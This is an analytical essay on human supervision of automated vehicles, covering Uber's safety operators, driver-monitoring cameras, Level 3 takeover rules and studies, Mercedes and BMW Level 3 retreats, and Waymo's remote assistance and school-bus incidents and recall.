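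Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other monitored the car's path and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and merged the two jobs so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. According to the NTSB, the second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of their job. The reminder may have been more valuable, because it would have been harder for the driver to watch television beside a colleague, and because Wolfe and colleagues found that searching in pairs did not help people detect rare targets.

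Uber could have checked on the operator without a second person, since every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Because the checks mostly followed complaints, we can't tell from them how many other operators were breaking the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no reprimands, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

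When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also removed the braking delay, left the Volvo's safety systems on and changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, but the company already knew the crash in detail when it ran the test.

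### What safety drivers' records can show

Uber's earlier record is more favourable to safety drivers. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. In two, a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In another, the test car hit a bollard that was bent into its lane. In the remaining case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away but hit a parked car. That operator did what the job requires and probably prevented a much worse crash.

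None of these cars hit a pedestrian, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. The software was bad at predicting such crossings, so operators probably had to brake for some of them. The number is hard to estimate because the software could handle a pedestrian it classified correctly and tracked steadily, and people on foot also get out of the way.

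Crash records understate the value of safety drivers because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevent. Takeover records would be more informative. After each takeover, Uber's tablet prompted the operator to choose between two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd behaviour by the software. But a count of hazardous takeovers would still depend on the operator's guess about what the car would have done. A company could check those guesses by simulating each case without the takeover. It would also have to test whether operators were attentive on uneventful drives, because a long record without crashes, like the Tempe operator's before the crash, may only mean that the operator rarely needed to take over.

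### Cameras that check attention

In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of cars with Level 2 automation to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Some cars now use a camera that follows the driver's gaze. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows that such a system can fail. In two crashes in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

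In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's infotainment screen and only glanced briefly at the road. Each brief glance was enough to reset the timer for Ford's distraction alerts. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so she could have held a phone there without triggering an alert. She was also impaired and driving far above the speed limit, so a better camera might not have prevented that crash.

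Of the Tempe operator's last 23 looks down, 16 lasted less than three seconds. A timer that sounded after three seconds and reset each time she looked up would not have sounded for any of those 16. It would have sounded during her final look, about three seconds before impact, leaving her about one second to start braking by NTSB's estimate. A five-second timer would have sounded just as she looked up. A system that added up her glances over several minutes could have identified the problem much earlier in the drive, while a supervisor still had time to stop the car. NTSB likewise wants driver monitoring to evaluate patterns of glances over longer periods.

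The United States has no federal performance standard for these cameras, and NTSB sees an urgent need for one. The European New Car Assessment Programme and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already use stricter tests. In its press release on the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) also notes that drivers can turn off automatic emergency braking while using hands-free BlueCruise. Uber had disabled the same protection on the Volvo in Tempe.

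### Tesla's supervised cars and robotaxis

Tesla's Full Self-Driving can change lanes and obey traffic signals, but the company says it requires a "fully attentive" driver. Ordinary owners therefore have much the same job as Uber's operators, without the three weeks of training or a supervisor. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the attention checks in Autopilot, its simpler system. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter in which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it.

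The videos can't show how common sleeping is, since people post striking clips and some may be staged. If they are genuine, though, the attention checks failed to keep those drivers awake. NHTSA has two investigations into Full Self-Driving. One covers 2.9 million cars and began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. NHTSA escalated the other, which covers 3.2 million cars, in March 2026 over concerns that the system might not detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility, a warning most needed by drivers who have stopped watching.

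Tesla's robotaxis at first carried a human safety monitor in the front seat, but the company began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. It found 19 crashes with monitors in the car and 24 without them, including three in which a remote operator was driving. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash. To learn whether the monitors had prevented crashes, one would also need the mileage of the monitored cars and would have to account for changes in the software and the streets. The Uber record suggests another problem with the comparison, since a monitor can do little about a car that hits the robotaxi from behind.

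By August 2026, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without anyone supervising from inside the cars (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so a person inside could not steer it away from a hazard even if they noticed one in time. NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Tesla still uses safety drivers in some tests. The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* describes Cybercabs near Detroit in November 2026 with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers.

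## Cars that ask the driver to take over

Level 3 automation, also called conditional automation, relies on help requests instead of continuous human monitoring. While the system is driving, the driver may answer email or watch a film, but has to resume control within a limited time if the car sends a takeover request. Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, a Level 3 driver who looks at a screen is using the car as its maker intended. The car therefore has to detect problems early enough for a distracted person to put down a phone, look up, understand the traffic and act.

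### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, the main kind of Level 3 system in private cars. These systems may drive only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The original version took effect in January 2021 and capped the speed at 60 km/h. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, has applied since January 2023 and allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself while stopping because nobody has taken over. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), four later supplements cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference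 and lane changes, but none alters the takeover sequence.

The car may ask the driver to take over because of a planned or an unplanned event. A planned event is one the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route. The car must send the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. For these, the car must send the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must do the same if part of the system fails, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

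The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, then sends a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go up to 30 seconds without a warning and up to 45 seconds without a takeover request.

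This is the sequence for a car that keeps going at 130 km/h while it waits for an answer:

| Seconds after the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other distractions on its own screens |
| 4 | 144 m | Has escalated the warning by now, with vibration |
| 10 | 361 m | May begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre |
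| 19 | 524 m | Comes to a standstill if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre is the safe fallback. The car turns on its hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the engine restarts. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

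A separate rule covers imminent collisions, which the regulation defines as those the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then brake by itself, as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate. In Tempe, Uber's software instead delayed braking for a second to give the operator time to act.

A broader pending regulation would require automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections on 30 July, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

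### How long drivers take to respond

Ten seconds is more than three times the mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton found in a 2017 review of 25 studies, though individual results ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds. Drivers seem to take longer when they have a larger time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. With budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, the mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. When Eriksson and Stanton ran a simulator experiment with no time limit, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds.

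The largest analysis comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79, the longest in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparing conditions within the same study gave these differences:

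| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that isn't handheld | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

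The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is a reason to be wary of the overall mean, because a volunteer who has just taken over in a simulator expects to do it again, while an owner may receive the first urgent request after months of uneventful commuting. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

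Average response times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose that drivers holding a phone take 3.6 seconds on average, close to the figure in the meta-analysis, with an invented but plausible standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 needs more than 7 seconds and about one in 120 needs more than 10. A carmaker that tested 30 people might never see the slowest responses, but they would occur every day in a fleet that sent thousands of requests a day.

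### From holding the wheel to understanding the road

These studies mostly time the first movement of the brake or steering wheel, which a driver can make without knowing what is happening outside. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and separates two moments that researchers have often confused. The first is motor readiness, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. It takes about the same time in very different situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The second is the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or brake pedal pressure of more than 10%.

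Even the second moment may come before the driver understands the scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but one study that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers given that much time still understood the situation poorly.

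Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to deal with the hazard after the driver has taken control. In the studies that recommended a time budget, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are the minimum wait before the car starts its fallback, not a time budget, and an unplanned hazard may be much less than ten seconds away.

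If a driver responds to a request just by gripping the wheel, the regulation requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before handing over control, for example that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. But a camera can only confirm where the driver is looking, and a driver who has been looking at the road for half a second may not yet know that a motorcycle is coming up on the left.

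Researchers judge a takeover by the driving that follows it. One common measure is the minimum time to collision, the smallest value of the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Other measures include sideways acceleration, how far the car strays from its place in the lane, how unsteadily the driver steers, and how demanding the driver found the takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators and found no accepted standard. The choice of measure can affect whether a takeover is judged good, because a driver who brakes abruptly may keep a long time to collision but still find the takeover unpleasant, and the braking could surprise the driver behind.

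If the car asks early, a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a suitable buffer. Their framework is still a proposal, and it would require the car to judge the driver's state as well as its own limits.

### A late warning at motorway speed

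A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second. Suppose a broken-down lorry is blocking its lane, and the car recognises the lorry and sends a request from 600 metres away. If nobody responds, the car can wait the full ten seconds, brake gently and stop after 524 metres, 76 metres short of the lorry. The driver's response time hardly affects safety in this case, though a driver who responds quickly could change lanes and avoid the stop.

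Now suppose the car recognises the lorry at 250 metres, less than 7 seconds away. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to take over travels 98 metres in that time and can stop in the remaining 152 by braking at 4.3 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 6 seconds has only 33 metres left and can't stop. The car can't wait ten seconds for a response either. Gentle braking needs 163 metres, so the car must start braking within 2.4 seconds, while the request is still active.

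At 60 metres, it is too late for the driver to help. The lorry is 1.7 seconds away, and even if the car immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it will hit the lorry at about 67 km/h. If the car never recognises the lorry, it won't brake or ask the driver to take over, and the driver may be watching a film instead of the road.

For a hazard like this, an automatic stop helps wherever a request would, and also at some distances where a request comes too late. The driver is more useful when stopping is a poor solution, or when the car can tell that something is wrong but not what to do about it, as in roadworks with confusing lane markings. Both the stop and the request depend on the car recognising the problem. Regulation 157 requires the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back", and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation.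 But engineers can only declare the types they have thought of, and errors that the car doesn't flag are likely to come from types they haven't.

Real cars can warn the driver very late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that exceeded the limits of their automated steering. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. Both warning times are shorter than the shortest average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

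The fallback has limits too. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so there is good reason to require automatic lane changes at higher speeds. But the car can reach the hard shoulder only if there is one, the lanes in between are clear and its sensors still work.

### Drive Pilot and its rivals

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. Its Drive Pilot arrived in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). It worked in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph (Slashdot, *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*). In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Mercedes also issued a software update that made the system available more often, including in some construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025).

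In January 2026, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers, and says regulations still restrict where such systems can operate. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was also dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series that year, and that Stellantis had shelved its own in 2025. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand was still too low to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global puts the price of such systems at €6,000 to €7,000 and says they regularly deactivated, which disappointed customers.

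The products were expensive, and owners could seldom use them. In these reports, no one blames drivers for failing to answer a request. A system that hands back control whenever conditions become doubtful may be doing what its safety case requires, but the interruptions make it less useful to an owner who has paid thousands of euros for it.

According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, now for speeds up to 81 mph (the 130 km/h limit in Regulation 157), and is testing a driverless Level 4 car in Abu Dhabi. Meanwhile, American buyers of the new S-Class get what the company calls a "Level 2++" system. It can help in more places, but without Level 3, these drivers have to go back to supervising the car all the time.

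### Whether to skip Level 3

Some people argue that carmakers should go straight from supervised driving to cars that never need a driver's help, because Level 3 gives an emergency task to the person least prepared for it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two research groups, Butmee et al. and Pipkorn et al., that found drivers could hardly regain stable control after a takeover in some cases. Both groups recommended that in those cases the car stop by itself instead of sending a request.

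Level 3 design also faces a dilemma over the fallback, which is what the car does when the driver doesn't respond. If the fallback is safe enough to use every time, the car is close to Level 4 and hardly needs the driver for safety. If it isn't, everyone on the road depends on the slowest drivers responding in time. Defenders of Level 3 can answer that a fallback may be acceptable as a rare last resort without being good enough for daily use, and that drivers keep its use rare by answering most requests. It is tolerable for a car to stop on the hard shoulder once a year because its driver fainted, but not at every set of roadworks.

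The better argument for Level 3 is that it improves on Level 2, where most cars with automated steering are now. Level 2 requires constant supervision, which people do badly even over short periods. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) describes an experiment in which 20 people drove a simulator for about five minutes at a time, either by hand or while supervising the automation. They also listened for a target tone while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Their brains responded less strongly to the tone when they were supervising, which suggests that they were paying less attention to their surroundings. A driver can notice a loud alarm without having been paying attention. Even the Tempe operator, who spent much of her drive looking down, took control within three seconds when the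 software sounded an alert early in the trip.

However, the alarm is guaranteed only for problems that the car recognises. As an invented example, suppose that a supervising driver would catch 850 of 1,000 hazards that the automation can't handle alone. If a Level 3 car flags 950 of them in time, and the driver or the fallback deals with 98% of those, 931 end safely and Level 3 is the better design. If it flags only 800, the number falls to 784 and supervision is better. The two designs are equal when the car flags about 87% of the hazards.

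The takeover studies don't show that percentage, because almost all of them begin with the car asking the driver to take over. Regulation 157 requires cars to store data about interactions between the system and the driver, which could show how often real drivers respond late. Hazards the car doesn't flag would be harder to count, since many would appear only as crashes or as interventions by drivers who happened to look up.

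A manufacturer can raise the percentage by limiting the system to easy conditions. In a 40 mph traffic jam, there are few kinds of hazard to recognise, and a car that gets no answer can wait ten seconds and stop within about 220 metres. Level 3 is therefore easiest to justify in the slow traffic where Mercedes first offered it, but too few buyers wanted to pay for a system that worked only there. At 81 mph the system would be useful on far more journeys, but waiting and stopping would take more than twice the distance, so the car would have to recognise its limits much earlier.

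## Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin school bus

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its help requests go to a human agent who may be thousands of miles away. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the agent gives advice while the car's software keeps driving. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted an agent to say whether the bus's signals were active. They were, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. The car had detected that it needed help, waited safely and reached a person in time, but that person gave the wrong answer.

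### How a car asks, and what it does with the answer

Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Ryan McNamara, head of operations, replied for Waymo. Nobody watches a Waymo between its requests for help. According to McNamara, the car sends a request in an ambiguous situation where more context may help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". This low threshold gives the car a second opinion on cases it has probably judged correctly, but the remote agents have more questions to answer.

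Each request goes to an available agent certified for that type of task. According to Waymo's *Fleet response*, the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can also rewind the video.

Some requests are simple checks, such as whether the car is clean or still has somebody in it. In most exchanges on the road, the car sends a question and a human agent answers it. For example, if traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the question may be which lane they close. The agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to follow.

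Remote assistance agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If it loses the connection, its safe fallback is to keep driving until it finds a place to pull over.

The car can also reject advice. McNamara describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Waymo tests every software release to check that its cars refuse unsafe paths.

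Waymo's remote assistance agents can't steer a car, except that a specially trained agent can move one that has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a case in which advice was not enough. After a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, a Waymo stopped sideways during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. A police officer contacted Waymo through a code on the car, climbed in and drove it away. Waymo says this all took less than three minutes, but the ambulance had to find another route.

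### Staffing, delays and what the companies keep secret

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. A fleet with safety drivers would need one person in every car on the road. So few agents can support the fleet only if cars seldom need help at the same time, because a burst of requests can overload the agents.

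About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American offices, and about 250 milliseconds for the Philippine offices. A car at 25 mph covers 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. Most of the wait for an answer comes from finding a free agent, who must then look at the scene and choose a reply.

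Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles need help and how often the help changes what a vehicle does. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, every company refused to disclose how often its remote agents step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests reveals little about performance, since its cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies measure such things differently and that the numbers could mislead.

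Waymo's staffing figures also don't show how often its agents answer requests from the cars. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour. If 70 agents spent half of each hour answering requests, at 20 seconds per answer, they would give one answer for every four miles driven. If they spent 2% of the hour, they would give one for every 95 miles. Both rates are compatible with what Waymo has published.

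Markey's office argues that frequent help requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. But a company can also have a high request rate because it has programmed its cars to request help at the slightest uncertainty, which may be safer than requesting it rarely. It would be more useful to know how many responses from remote staff change the vehicle's plan, and how many of those are wrong.

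The replies show other differences between the companies. A dash in this table means that Markey's office gives no figure or that the letters describe no notable difference.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst latency | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – | The only company with agents overseas |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Agents approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour |
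| Zoox | – | 333 ms | Staff monitor the fleet but join in only on request |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | Vehicles usually have a human supervisor on board |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents work 12-hour shifts |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph |

Latency matters most at Tesla, because a remote driver who sees delayed video steers for a situation that has changed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car that brakes and steers itself can tolerate more delay, but the office found no research on how much is safe for remote assistance.

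### The exchange on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin case. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side. The street has two lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

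The empty Waymo was heading east in the left lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

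The other five vehicles presumably had human drivers, so having a human driver doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will stop for a school bus. But the Waymo had already correctly stopped, and only needed to stay there until the bus folded in its signs.

### Why one wrong word was enough

The agent's answer was false. NTSB has not reported why the agent gave it, and the exchange leaves room for several explanations.

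The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is the right answer if either is false, so the reply doesn't show which one the agent got wrong. An agent who could see the bus but not its lights might also have chosen "No" to mean "not that I can see". Two separate questions, each with an "unsure" option, would have removed that ambiguity. The NTSB has not described the choices on the agent's screen, which may have included "unsure".

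The agent's view may have been poor. The agent depended on the Waymo's cameras, while NTSB had video evidence of the scene and the bus had several external cameras, including some on the stop arms. The three vehicles in the near westbound lane passed between the Waymo and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent may also have seen at least one driver continue past the bus and concluded that the bus's signals were off. Rewinding the video would have helped with a blocked view, but NTSB has not established whether the agent did this or how long the agent looked.

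Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. Waymo's agents without American licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan, where the usual delay is about 150 milliseconds. The signals were on before the question and still on after the answer, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

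The agent may also have answered out of habit. Waymo's cars send questions even when their confidence is high, so agents may see many prompts when there is no hazard. An agent who nearly always answers "No" could overlook the exception, as baggage screeners do with rare threats. Waymo hasn't published how often "Yes" is the right answer to this prompt.

The last safeguard was the car's ability to reject advice. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox had given one of the strongest, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". McNamara made a narrower claim for Waymo, that a car can reject a suggestion and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. A car can use its own sensors to check whether a path is blocked, for example by a cyclist.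 But the agent in Austin gave the car a wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active, and the lane past the bus may well have been clear. The car was also poorly placed to recognize the error, because it had asked the agent for that very fact.

It could still treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. In an invented example, a car thinks there is a 50% chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

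0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1%, so it should still wait after one agent says "No". A second agent's "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.3%, and the car could go. This assumes the agents make mistakes independently, which they might not if both look at the same blocked view. If the car had been 90% sure at the start that the bus was loading, it should wait even after two agents had said "No".

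A rule that lets a "Yes" keep the car stopped, but requires the car to confirm a "No" with its own sensors before moving, would have caused only a short delay in Austin whenever the remote agent correctly answered "No". The rule would be less suitable for a car blocking an ambulance, because staying still would also do harm.

Waymo scores its remote assistance agents on correctness and speed, reviews samples of their work and retrains them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete more training. These measures can reduce the error rate, but none of them stops a wrong answer before it reaches the car. If agents gave 1,000 answers an hour and got 99.9% of them right, they would still give about 24 wrong answers a day.

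The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or said whether the car would have stayed stopped if nobody had answered. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher, warns against guessing the cause before the investigators finish. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the relevant measure is the safety of the robotaxi and the remote assistant together. By that measure, a mistake that endangers children at a bus stop counts the same whether the software or the remote assistant made it.

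### The recall and the 2026 query

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses in Austin and Atlanta for months, and the company had traced the problem to a different fault. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency describes the investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

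NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. The software had a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. It sent new software to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall in December.

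Waymo's description of this fault involves no remote agent. The car was confident in a wrong conclusion, so the error went unflagged unless the car requested help for some other reason. People noticed it afterwards from bus cameras, bystanders' reports and Waymo's own records. Koopman notes that most of the known cases come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depends on people witnessing them.

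The January incident came two months after the fix. The new software was supposed to make a car wait for a school bus even when the road ahead was clear, but it wouldn't necessarily do so if a remote assistance agent told the car that the bus had no active signals.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The article also mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure probably describes the period before the fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka,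 2025), an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations, already cited 19 incidents there on 24 November 2025, a week after the last car received the new software. The number of incidents since the fix is therefore unclear.

NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents. If wrong answers from remote assistance agents caused several of them, changing the driving software will not be enough. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

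Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, and Koopman writes that the company refused. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Keeping the cars off the road at those times or routing them away from buses would have worked without anyone having to notice an error or answer a question.

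Lawmakers have concentrated on the remote human agents. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that covers the agents' location and qualifications, as well as latency and reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets new standards for remote staff and requires companies to report more data. Limits on location and latency would probably not have prevented the Austin error, since the agent was in the United States and the car was stopped. Reports of how often agents give wrong answers would be more relevant.

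### A child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone and braked but still hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the side of the road.

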